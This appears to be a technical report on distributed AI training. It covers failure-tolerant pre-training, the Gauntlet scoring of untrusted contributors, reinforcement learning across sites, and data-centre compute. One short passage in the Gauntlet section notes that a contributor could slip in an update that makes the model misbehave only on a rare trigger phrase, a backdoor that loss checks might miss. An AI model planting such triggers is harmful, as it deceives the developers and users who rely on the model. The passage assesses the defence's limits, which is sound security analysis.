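### Goodput in simulation

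Google measures reliability as goodput, the share of paid-for chip time that goes into useful training steps. It simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average. In the table, "elastic" training is ordinary training that drops any group with a failed chip and, after a pause, continues with the rest.

| Chips | Time between failures | Ordinary training | Elastic ordinary training | Decoupled, 8 replicas | Decoupled, 16 replicas |
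|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, elastic training would take about 1.5 times as long as Decoupled DiLoCo to do the same useful work. Google's blog post about the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% with 27% rather than with elastic training's 58%. This makes the gain look much larger, but 58% is the fairer baseline because large developers already use elastic training, as Google has said it did for Gemini 2.5.

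All these goodput figures come from a simulator, and Google chose the failure rate arbitrarily. At the rates Meta reports for Llama 3 and for 100,000 GPUs, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 to 350,000 chips do in Google's simulation, so elastic training would keep goodput at roughly 80%. But Google assumes the cluster takes only tens of seconds to reorganise after a failure. If it took several minutes, as Meta's did, goodput would be much lower.

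### Tests with real models

Google also trained real models, using roughly a thousand chips, and simulated some of the conditions.

| Test | What was real | What was simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality despite failures | A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens | Failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips | Text score of 69.8, against 70.1 for ordinary training without failures |
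| Quality at different sizes | Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters | Nothing | Scores similar to ordinary training at each size |
| Mixed hardware | Two types of TPU in one run | An extra 10% variation in speed | No idle time and similar scores |
| Part-time chips | A 2-billion-parameter model | Chips becoming available and leaving | Up to 38% less training time |
| Distant sites | A 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions | Nothing | About as fast as in one data centre |

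The trillion-token run is the strongest evidence on quality. It used eight replicas and about 3e22 FLOP, four times as much compute as the 9-billion-parameter model. Scores on image tasks were also almost the same, at 58.6 and 58.7. After further training on instructions, the results were more mixed. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower on a hard exam benchmark (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on school arithmetic (35.4 against 23.8).

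More replicas improve goodput but can reduce quality. In tests with a two-billion-parameter model, quality held steady up to eight replicas and was slightly worse with 16. Google expects larger models and more training data to reduce this drop in quality.

The mixed-hardware test shows why the grace window matters. Four replicas ran on one type of TPU and four on another, and the slowest was 18% slower than the fastest. (The types are given as v5e and v5p in the paper's text, but as v6e and v5p in its table and the blog post.) When the synchroniser waited for all eight replicas, goodput was 84%. When it acted as soon as one reported, goodput rose to 100%, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

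This could let a company combine old and new chips, or chips that reach different sites at different times, and use chips that are free only at night. In the part-time test, four replicas ran throughout, and up to 12 more joined for half of the run's total computing. Google kept total computing the same in every case.

| Extra chips while available | Training time, elastic ordinary training | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo |
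|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A value of 1 is the time without extra chips. Small additions slowed ordinary training because it had to stop and reorganise whenever chips joined. Decoupled DiLoCo's times match what perfect use of the extra chips would give. With 300% more chips for half the work, for example, that half takes 0.125 instead of 0.5, so the total is 0.625. Real spare capacity would probably be less convenient. Changing the number of replicas did not reduce model quality.

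For the 12-billion-parameter run, Douillard reports links of 2 to 5 Gbps between regions and a speed more than 20 times that of ordinary training. Ordinary training usually has far better links, and Douillard calls the comparison somewhat contrived. The more useful finding is that distance barely slowed Decoupled DiLoCo, because each exchange finished while the replicas were computing.

### Why the largest clusters have most to gain

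The simulations suggest that a run with M replicas has about the same goodput as an ordinary elastic run with 1/M as many chips. For example, a run with eight replicas across 1.2 million chips and an elastic run on 150,000 chips both have a goodput of 88%.

The owners of the largest clusters therefore have a reason to adopt loosely coupled training even if all their chips are in one place. A developer with 32,000 GPUs has little to gain, because it loses only 3–5% of its training time to failures. In Google's simulation, the owner of 1.2 million chips would get 52% more useful training from the same hardware. Once an owner's replicas no longer depend on each other at every step, moving some of them to another site is a much smaller change.

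The gain has to outweigh any loss of quality. At 150,000 chips, eight replicas would raise goodput from 88% to 98%, enough for about 11% more training. But plain DiLoCo with eight replicas needs an estimated 25% more compute to reach the same quality on a 2.4-billion-parameter model (see the last section), so at that cluster size it could waste more compute than it saves. Google's benchmark results suggest a smaller penalty for Decoupled DiLoCo, but benchmark scores are too noisy to rule out a penalty.

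Meta's system, an alternative for large developers, recovers much of the lost time without synchronising less often, but it needs fast links between buildings. Reliability is a reason to divide a run into replicas that can fail separately, but a company that already has those links may prefer to keep exchanging gradients at every step.

### When the machines belong to strangers

Open networks have to cope with much less reliable machines. Snewin describes Node-0, a public run in which Pluralis split a 7.5-billion-parameter model by layers among consumer GPUs. In some rounds, a machine averaged its gradients with only 10% of the others holding the same layers. Pluralis let training continue with these partial averages and averaged some of the parameters directly every five steps to reduce the differences between copies of the same layers. It removed any machine that failed two rounds in a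 row.

New machines could also slow the network down. At first, Node-0 sent them work immediately to measure their speed. When slow machines kept joining and leaving, this took work away from the fast ones, so Pluralis moved new machines to the back of the queue.

Covenant-72B kept spare peers to cover absences. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them. Some of the unused submissions came from deliberate spares, and others failed the network's checks. An estimate of the chips an open network needs should include this overhead, which for Covenant-72B was about 1.4 submissions for every one used.

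Contributors can also send faulty or harmful updates, or copy someone else's work to collect a reward without training. Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet to detect this.

### How Gauntlet scores contributions

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet with a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in tokens. The network's validator program scores contributors in several steps.

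**Basic checks.** The validator checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format. Peers also send a few of their model's parameters so the validator can see whether their copy is up to date. Each failed check cuts part of the peer's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row would leave 24% of that part.

**Effect on the model.** The validator takes a small step in the direction of the peer's update and tests the model on random training text:

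**loss score = loss before the step − loss after the step**

A useful update gets a positive score. Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator tests only a few peers each time, so it ranks those peers and keeps a running rating for each, much as online games rate their players.

To detect copying, the validator assigns each peer data to train on. An honest update should improve the model more on that data than on random text. If an update lowers the loss by 0.005 on the assigned data and by 0.003 on random text, for example, the peer scores +1, or −1 if the results are reversed. The validator keeps a running average of these scores, μ. A peer that copies an update trained on someone else's data should score +1 and −1 about equally often, so its μ stays near zero.

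**Selection and payment.** The final score is

**peer score = μ × rating**

A copier scores close to zero even if the copied update is excellent. The 1.2-billion-parameter run used the 15 highest-scoring peers in each round, and Covenant-72B used up to 20. Payment depends on the square of the difference between a peer's score and the lowest score. If the lowest score is zero, a peer scoring 10 earns ten times as much as ten peers scoring 1 combined. This encourages contributors to combine their GPUs into one strong peer instead of registering many weak ones.

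Before averaging, the system also rescales the updates so that no peer can dominate by sending huge values. Covenant-72B scaled them relative to their median size. With 20 contributors, each therefore has roughly a twentieth of the influence.

The 1.2-billion-parameter model did about as well as one trained with AdamW for the same number of steps. It matched the AdamW model's 51.0% on HellaSwag and scored 71.4% on PIQA, against the AdamW model's 71.9%. But the peers chose how much data to process, so its token count is estimated at between 100 and 200 billion, compared with 120 billion for the AdamW model.

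### What Gauntlet does not guarantee

Gauntlet rewards updates that reduce the loss, but it doesn't prove that a peer did a particular calculation or used only approved data. Lidin and colleagues chose this design so that peers could find better ways to train, for example by processing more data than the rules require.

The system's developers acknowledge that it may still miss some harmful behaviour, and that a bad update can do damage before the peer's score falls. For instance, an update that made the model misbehave only in response to a rare phrase might hardly change the loss on random text. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator tested the loss scores of only five peers per round but used updates from 15. Rescaling limits the harm from one peer, but an attacker who controlled several would have more influence.

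There is also little evidence that the ratings work against determined attackers. In controlled simulations, the ratings correctly picked out a peer that trained on twice as much data and a peer that had fallen three steps behind, but neither was trying to deceive the validator.

Participants still have to trust some central parties. For the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most tokens staked supplied the list of selected peers and the location of the checkpoints. The run also depended on a cloud storage provider, as Covenant-72B's did.

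### Approving participants instead

Like INTELLECT-1, Psyche's Consilience admitted only approved participants. This makes cheating less likely, since the organisers know who is taking part and can exclude anyone who misbehaves. Machines can still fail, though, and INTELLECT-1 had to let them join and leave during training.

Approving machines offers less protection if approval is easy to get. Node-0 used a program to authorise each machine, but its only defence against false work was a weak check that participants were running the right code. Snewin says that later versions should add stronger verification, as well as training methods that tolerate malicious updates.

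For a group of universities, companies or governments that know each other, contracts and audits could replace much of Gauntlet's scoring. Such a group could also use Decoupled DiLoCo, which would be harder for an open network. In an early version of Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues let peers' copies of the model drift apart, but the validator could no longer distinguish poor scores caused by bad updates from those caused by differences between the copies. They went back to keeping the copies identical, so peers have to synchronise in fixed rounds.

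## Spreading reinforcement learning across sites

After pre-training on text, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems or software repairs, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One step has four parts:

1. Generators, machines that each hold a copy of the model, write several attempts at every task. (Papers call an attempt a rollout.)
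2. A program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
3. The trainer compares the scores and updates the model's parameters, or weights.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators.

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap Matching*, the open-source standard for the third part is GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the group provides no signal.

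Generators don't need each other's results. They receive weights and send back text, so they can be far apart. The trainer's chips have to exchange gradients, as in pre-training, so they normally stay in one cluster.

### Training on slightly old attempts

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, generators keep working with their current copy of the model while new weights are being sent. If they waited for new weights after every step, slow links would leave them idle, and the trainer would then have to wait for their attempts. Because they don't wait, the trainer learns from attempts by a slightly older model, often two to five steps behind, according to Epoch AI.

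Problems arise when that copy is too old. The trainer weights each token by

**ratio = probability in the trainer's model ÷ probability in the generator's copy**

The ratio is 1 when the two models give a token the same probability, and it tends to move further from 1 as the models diverge. A common rule ignores an update if the ratio is already outside 0.8 to 1.2 and the update would push it further out, so old attempts contribute less to training. But the rule doesn't cap high ratios for tokens from below-average attempts. If the trainer's model gives such a token a much higher probability than the generator did, that token can dominate the update and destabilise training.

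Rare tokens make this worse. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability is 0.0001 in one model and 0.0015 in the other. The ratio is 15, although the probabilities differ by only 0.0014. Miahi's system therefore uses the difference between the probabilities, rather than their ratio, to decide which updates to drop. It also rejects attempts more than three versions old.

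### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect tested this approach with machines volunteered by strangers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company further trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding. The volunteers' machines generated the attempts, and a trusted cluster did the training. Epoch AI counted more than 800 participating machines.

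Each new copy of the model was 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average to reach the generators, at about 590 Mbps. In the main run, collecting enough checked attempts for a batch took another 29 minutes. The total, 43 minutes, was about as long as the trainer needed for two steps. Because the trainer used attempts from two steps earlier, its chips were rarely idle.

Generation used about four times as much compute as training, partly because the system discarded groups with no signal and generated more. Epoch AI adds that generation takes more chip time than you would expect from its FLOP count, because reading from memory limits its speed.

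Generation is also easier to check than training. As a generator writes, it records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. A validator then runs the finished text through the model in one pass and compares the fingerprints. This check, which has no equivalent in Gauntlet, can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text, and it detects a generator that used the wrong model or a version of the right model that needs less compute.

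The model improved only slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its 2025 score barely changed and its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. INTELLECT-2 is evidence that the logistics work, but weaker evidence that volunteers can produce a much stronger model.

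It also does not establish how much delay a large model can tolerate. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on attempts up to four steps old did no visible harm. Training was less stable at 32 billion parameters, but Jaghouar and colleagues did not separate the effect of delay from other causes.

Epoch AI points out that Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting. INTELLECT-3 is evidence that asynchronous reinforcement learning works at a larger scale, but it did not test slow links or untrusted machines. In December 2025, INTELLECT-2 was still the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI knew of.

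### Sending only the weights that changed

INTELLECT-2 sent every weight each time. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that this is mostly unnecessary, because about 99% of the weights that generators use stay the same from one step to the next.

The reason is that the trainer stores weights in 32 bits, while generators typically use versions rounded to 16 bits. For weights near 0.1, the available 16-bit values are about 0.0005 apart. A typical reinforcement learning update changes a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take around 160 updates in the same direction to move from one value to the next. Pre-training updates are much larger, with learning rates around 100 times higher.

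The trainer can therefore send only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. Each generator overwrites those weights and then has exactly the copy it would have got from a full download. Unlike SparseLoCo's compression, this method loses nothing the generator would have used.

Several groups have used the idea in real runs. In *AuroraRL* (2026), Ruan, Luo and colleagues trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions. Miahi used 14 Macs in four countries as generators for one B200. The coding-tool company Cursor describes a much larger run in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Fireworks AI, Cursor's generation provider, gives figures from a sample set-up in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*.

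| Source | Parameters | Full copy | Typical update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 108 MB |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 GB | About 200 MB |
| Miahi | 8.3 billion | 9 GB | 82 MB |
| Fireworks AI | Not given | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB |
| Cursor | 1.04 trillion | Not given | "A handful of gigabytes" |

Generators still need a full copy when they join or fall far behind. Miahi's trainer published one every 20 versions. In Fireworks AI's example, periodic full copies reduced the overall saving from 98% to 94%.

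Sending a full copy of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 seconds at 1 Gbps, while generating a batch takes about 45 seconds. By sending only the changes, Ruan and colleagues came within 9% of the speed of a single data centre with a fast network. They also got 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as on reserved clusters, because they could rent GPUs by the hour from whichever provider had them.

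*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a similar lossless method that uses about 100 times less communication, and Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* introduces an open-source version.

### One update for a 72-billion-parameter model

The roughly 50-fold to 130-fold savings in the table would shrink an update for a model the size of Covenant-72B from 144 GB to between 1.1 and 2.9 GB.

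Very little data travels in the other direction. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 attempts per round. If each attempt had 10,000 tokens and each token took eight bytes, a round would total about 330 MB, or 0.4 MB for each of 800 machines. The table compares this with SparseLoCo pre-training over 100 Mbps links.

| Task | Each site downloads | Download time | Each site uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training with 20 sites, once every 30 steps | 37 GB | 50 minutes | 2 GB |
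| Generating attempts, full copy each time | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | Under 1 MB |
| Generating attempts, changed weights only | 1.1 to 2.9 GB | 1.5 to 4 minutes | Under 1 MB |

Unlike with SparseLoCo, adding sites doesn't increase how much each one has to download. Generators need less memory than trainers, but each still has to hold the model, plus working memory for the attempts. A 72-billion-parameter model takes 72 GB at 8 bits per weight, so a home computer may have too little memory even if its internet connection is fast enough.

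### Company runs across data centres

Cursor's Composer 2 is the clearest large example. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code before reinforcement learning. The production run used GPUs in three regions, with generation in the United States and Europe. After every step, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to cloud storage, and each generation cluster rebuilt the model from there without connecting to the trainer. Generators could switch to newer weights partway through an attempt, so that a more recent version of the model produced the later tokens.

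This arrangement also handles failures well. Cursor reports that generation services and the simulated coding environments sometimes failed completely without stopping the training job. The environments use hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster, so this kind of training requires more than spare GPUs.

Cognition, another coding-agent company, used a similar design for SWE-1.7. The abstract of CoreWeave's conference talk *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026) describes globally distributed reinforcement learning with compressed weight updates sent between data centres. Companies can also rent the generation side. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* advertises weight updates to clusters around the world in under 40 seconds, with a six-second pause in generation.

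Miahi's experiment with Macs is the best evidence that home machines can generate attempts for reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on unseen biomedical questions rose from 29% to 63%, and most of the delay came from attempts waiting at the trainer, not from the network. Fourteen Macs were enough to keep the trainer, a single B200, busy, so the size of the trainer limits how many generators are useful.

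Splitting the trainer is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky divided it among four workers with a sparse version of DiLoCo and matched ordinary DiLoCo on maths, for models of up to 7 billion parameters. But the workers could train alone for only four or eight steps, because the generators' copies of the model would otherwise become too old. In the pre-training experiments, workers trained alone for 30 to 500 steps.

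### How much of frontier training could move

The share of frontier compute that goes to reinforcement learning seems to be growing, but public evidence doesn't give a reliable percentage. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that leading labs are intensely focused on scaling reinforcement learning. Its main example is OpenAI, which it says used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, most of the improvement between those models came after pre-training. But that doesn't show how much compute the improvement took, and newer models may have different bases.

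INTELLECT-2's four-to-one ratio does not answer this either, because it compares generation with training inside the reinforcement learning stage. It does allow a rough estimate of how much work could leave the main cluster:

**movable share of all training compute ≈ reinforcement learning's share × 4/5**

If reinforcement learning takes 10% of a developer's training compute, about 8% of the total could run elsewhere; if it takes 50%, about 40% could. The share of chip time could be higher, because generation often takes more than 90% of a reinforcement learning run in studies Miahi cites.

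### Who gains

The clearest winners are mid-sized companies that can obtain a strong base model and afford one good training cluster. With a four-to-one ratio, that cluster has to supply only about a fifth of the compute for reinforcement learning, and the company can rent the rest wherever it is available. Fireworks AI, which sells this service, argues that this opens frontier reinforcement learning to many more teams. Cursor's results support a narrower version of the claim. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, against 47.3% for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's own set-up, though some of that gain came from the extra training on code. The next version, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

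These companies depend on whoever paid for pre-training. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* (2026) reports that SWE-1.7 also started from a Kimi model. If Moonshot and similar developers stopped releasing their best weights, scattered generators would not replace those weights. Miahi cites a Reuters report that China is considering restrictions on its most sought-after models.

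For now, open base models are getting stronger. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe reinforcement learning on a model with almost 3 trillion parameters, which they consider closer to the frontier. But they had to redesign parts of their system for it, and even at 4 bits each, its weights would occupy about 1.5 terabytes. Few volunteers could host a copy, so open networks benefit mainly from smaller models.

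The largest developers can use the same methods with their own base models and the data centres that already serve their users. Reinforcement learning across sites therefore helps smaller companies compete on particular products, such as coding agents, more than it helps them train a frontier model from scratch. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, on a cluster equivalent to about a million H100s.

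## Counting the compute that companies and states can join up

SpaceXAI, Cursor's partner in that run, owns the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Linking sites is worthwhile only for a developer whose training run won't fit in any single site it can use, so this count starts with single sites.

### The largest single sites

Epoch AI's *Data Centers* tracks 99 sites using satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. These had the most computing power at the end of November 2026.

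| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

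An H100-equivalent is a rating based on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, about 2e15 operations per second, so real performance can differ. The estimates are also rough, and about 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. They also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a one-third increase for Colossus 2 on 27 November, because the estimate was revised, and a 44% increase for Prometheus three days later, because capacity was added.

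A site here means a group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart. The buildings might not share a network, so the figures are upper limits on the size of one cluster.

If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 100 days at 30% utilisation, it would perform

1.475 million × 1.98e15 FLOP per second × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7.6e27 FLOP,

or about 15 times the compute of Grok 4. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would halve that. SpaceXAI can't easily devote the whole site to one run, though, because it shares the chips with Anthropic and Cursor.

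Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A site planned at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 3.5 million at about that time, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4.5 million at the Wisconsin site by mid-2028. If construction stays on schedule, the largest runs could still fit at one site, but only a handful of developers would own or rent one that large.

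### What each company has elsewhere

Most chips are outside these giant sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The next table compares each company's total at the end of 2025 with the largest site that Epoch AI was tracking for it at the time. SpaceXAI's total covers the chips it used, most of which it owned.

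| Company | Total, H100-equivalents | Largest tracked site | Share in that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 210,000 | 4% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 370,000 | 11% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 470,000 | 19% |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | 170,000 | 7% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 250,000 | About a quarter |
| SpaceXAI | About 0.6 million | 280,000 | Almost half |

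The shares are approximate, partly because the totals include chips that companies had bought but not yet installed. They also shift whenever a big site opens. Prometheus, for example, grew to about 410,000 H100-equivalents within weeks of the year's end, which would have raised Meta's share to 18%.

Google would gain the most from linking sites. By mid-June 2026 it had thirteen tracked sites in operation, totalling about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but the largest held only 310,000. Four of the sites, with about half a million H100-equivalents in total, are in and around Omaha, close enough to connect with short fibre links. SpaceXAI, by contrast, has nearly all its compute in Memphis.

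A company that owns chips may not have all of them free for training. Google and Microsoft rent many of theirs to other companies, and Meta uses many to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what the leading AI developers actually used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
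| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Even these totals are far larger than the compute any one training run uses. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If most of it still went to experiments in 2025, all of OpenAI's final runs together used less than a quarter of its compute, or at most about 435,000 H100-equivalents on average. The Abilene data center alone now has more than twice that much.

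OpenAI's fleet is growing too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, and that forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic implied roughly four times as much computing power by the end of the year. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI's planned budget for 2026 is about the same as the estimated $47 billion it has cost to build and equip Colossus 2, the largest site in the world.

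### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's plan for a multi-site run splits the work because a run needing 10 gigawatts would use more power than the largest US power plant can produce. The plan uses 23 sites (the study's subtitle says "a dozen") across the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia. Each is next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. By the ratings used above, the sites would hold about 10 million H100-equivalents, nearly seven times as many as Colossus 2.

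The network turns out to be cheap.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 4,800 km of fibre, mostly the cost of burying it | $290 million |
| Optical switches | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

The fibre and switches add less than 0.5% to the cost of construction, and less than 0.2% to the total cost including chips. Even if the network cost ten times as much, it would still be a small part of the budget. The sites exchange full gradients at every step, so the plan also avoids the loss of quality that comes with DiLoCo.

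Smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid. In the United States, requests for more than 200 megawatts were taking over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt and leave the region struggling to replace several gigawatts of demand.

Epoch AI nevertheless expected companies to build bigger single sites first and to spread a training run across several sites only when they had no other option. A network over thousands of kilometres adds points of failure and needs permits from many states. A single site is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for scattered sites, while a method that needs heavy communication may work only in one place. Epoch AI expected single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and linked sites for anything above 10 gigawatts.

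So far, events mostly fit this forecast. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have passed a gigawatt, and Fairwater Wisconsin should reach nearly 2.3 gigawatts by 2028. SpaceXAI avoided the wait for grid power at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. But Microsoft has started linking sites that together draw about a gigawatt, well before it reached 10 gigawatts.

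### What companies have linked so far

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are the most prominent example of joined-up compute. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets them work on the same training job, and says the company has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for it. The sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Light covers that distance in fibre in about 6 milliseconds.

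Microsoft cites land and power as its reasons for spreading out. Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, says training now takes several data centres, but also that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached the same scale. The announcement does not name any model that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained across both sites.

Microsoft's linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents between them, fewer than Colossus 2 alone. Atlanta has 769,000, and Wisconsin had 446,000 at the last estimate.

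Google and Meta have trained models on chips in more than one building. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 by splitting each batch between several nearby data centre buildings. Meta trained its frontier model Muse Wonder on Prometheus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes that site as hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings that work as a single machine, but does not say how many GPUs or buildings one run used.

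Chip failures may lead Meta to link its buildings more loosely. Lee and colleagues report one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours during the Muse Wonder runs, which has since improved to one per 54,000. Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs working in lockstep. At the improved rate, a run using all of them would be interrupted about every three minutes.

Meta is also building for longer distances. Its *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer that connects thousands of GPUs across several data centres and regions. A third-party summary with the same title gives a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair of regions. If that is right, Meta already has more bandwidth between regions than the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan.

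NVIDIA seems to have tested the longest link of any large company. In 2025, it tried out training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, again splitting each batch between the sites.

| Project | Distance | What the company has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings | A finished model |
| Meta, Muse Wonder | Buildings at one site | A finished model; number of buildings not given |
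| NVIDIA, 340 billion parameters | 1,000 km | A test |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | 700 miles | A working network, but no named model |

The finished frontier models in the table were trained in buildings close together. Exchanging gradients over long distances looks feasible, based on the network arithmetic and NVIDIA's test, but no company has publicly named a frontier model that it pre-trained across distant regions.

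### Renting chips in many places

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 500,000 were at New Carlisle.

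Joining those lots into one pre-training run would be harder than joining two Fairwater sites. A tenant can't easily lay private fibre between rival clouds, so it would probably need a low-communication method. Anthropic's chips are also a mix of Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo on mixed hardware combined two types of TPU, which is an easier problem.

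A simpler way to use scattered lots is to give each one a job that fits inside it. Serving users, running experiments and generating attempts for reinforcement learning all divide up easily, and moving them to smaller sites frees the largest one for pre-training. For a company with at least one big site, that may be worth more than spreading a single training run across all its sites.

A mid-sized company has no such site, so it has more reason to try. Suppose it rents 20,000 B200s for 100 days, in ten lots of 2,000 from different clouds. At the $50 an hour for eight that Macrocosmos assumes, this costs $300 million. The chips are equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, which gives

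50,000 × 1.98e15 × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.6e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's rule gives a quality penalty of about 1.6 for ten replicas, so the model would be about as good as one from an ordinary run of 1.6e26 FLOP. That is a third of the compute used for Grok 4 and about a fiftieth of what Colossus 2 could do in the same time. The company would have a respectable model, but at this budget the shortage of chips would limit it far more than the distance between them.

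The only published run on scattered clusters that closely resembles this is Core Automation's, which used two sites. Model quality may suffer with more sites. In *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, Lorica (2026) mentions another experiment, across three supercomputers, that produced a worse model than centralised training. He cautions that the two experiments used different models and methods, so their results can't be compared directly.

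### Forty small sites or one large one

Lorica discussed a proposal to replace a 1-gigawatt campus with forty 25-megawatt sites. Large campuses face growing local opposition, and small sites might be able to use the grid's existing spare capacity.

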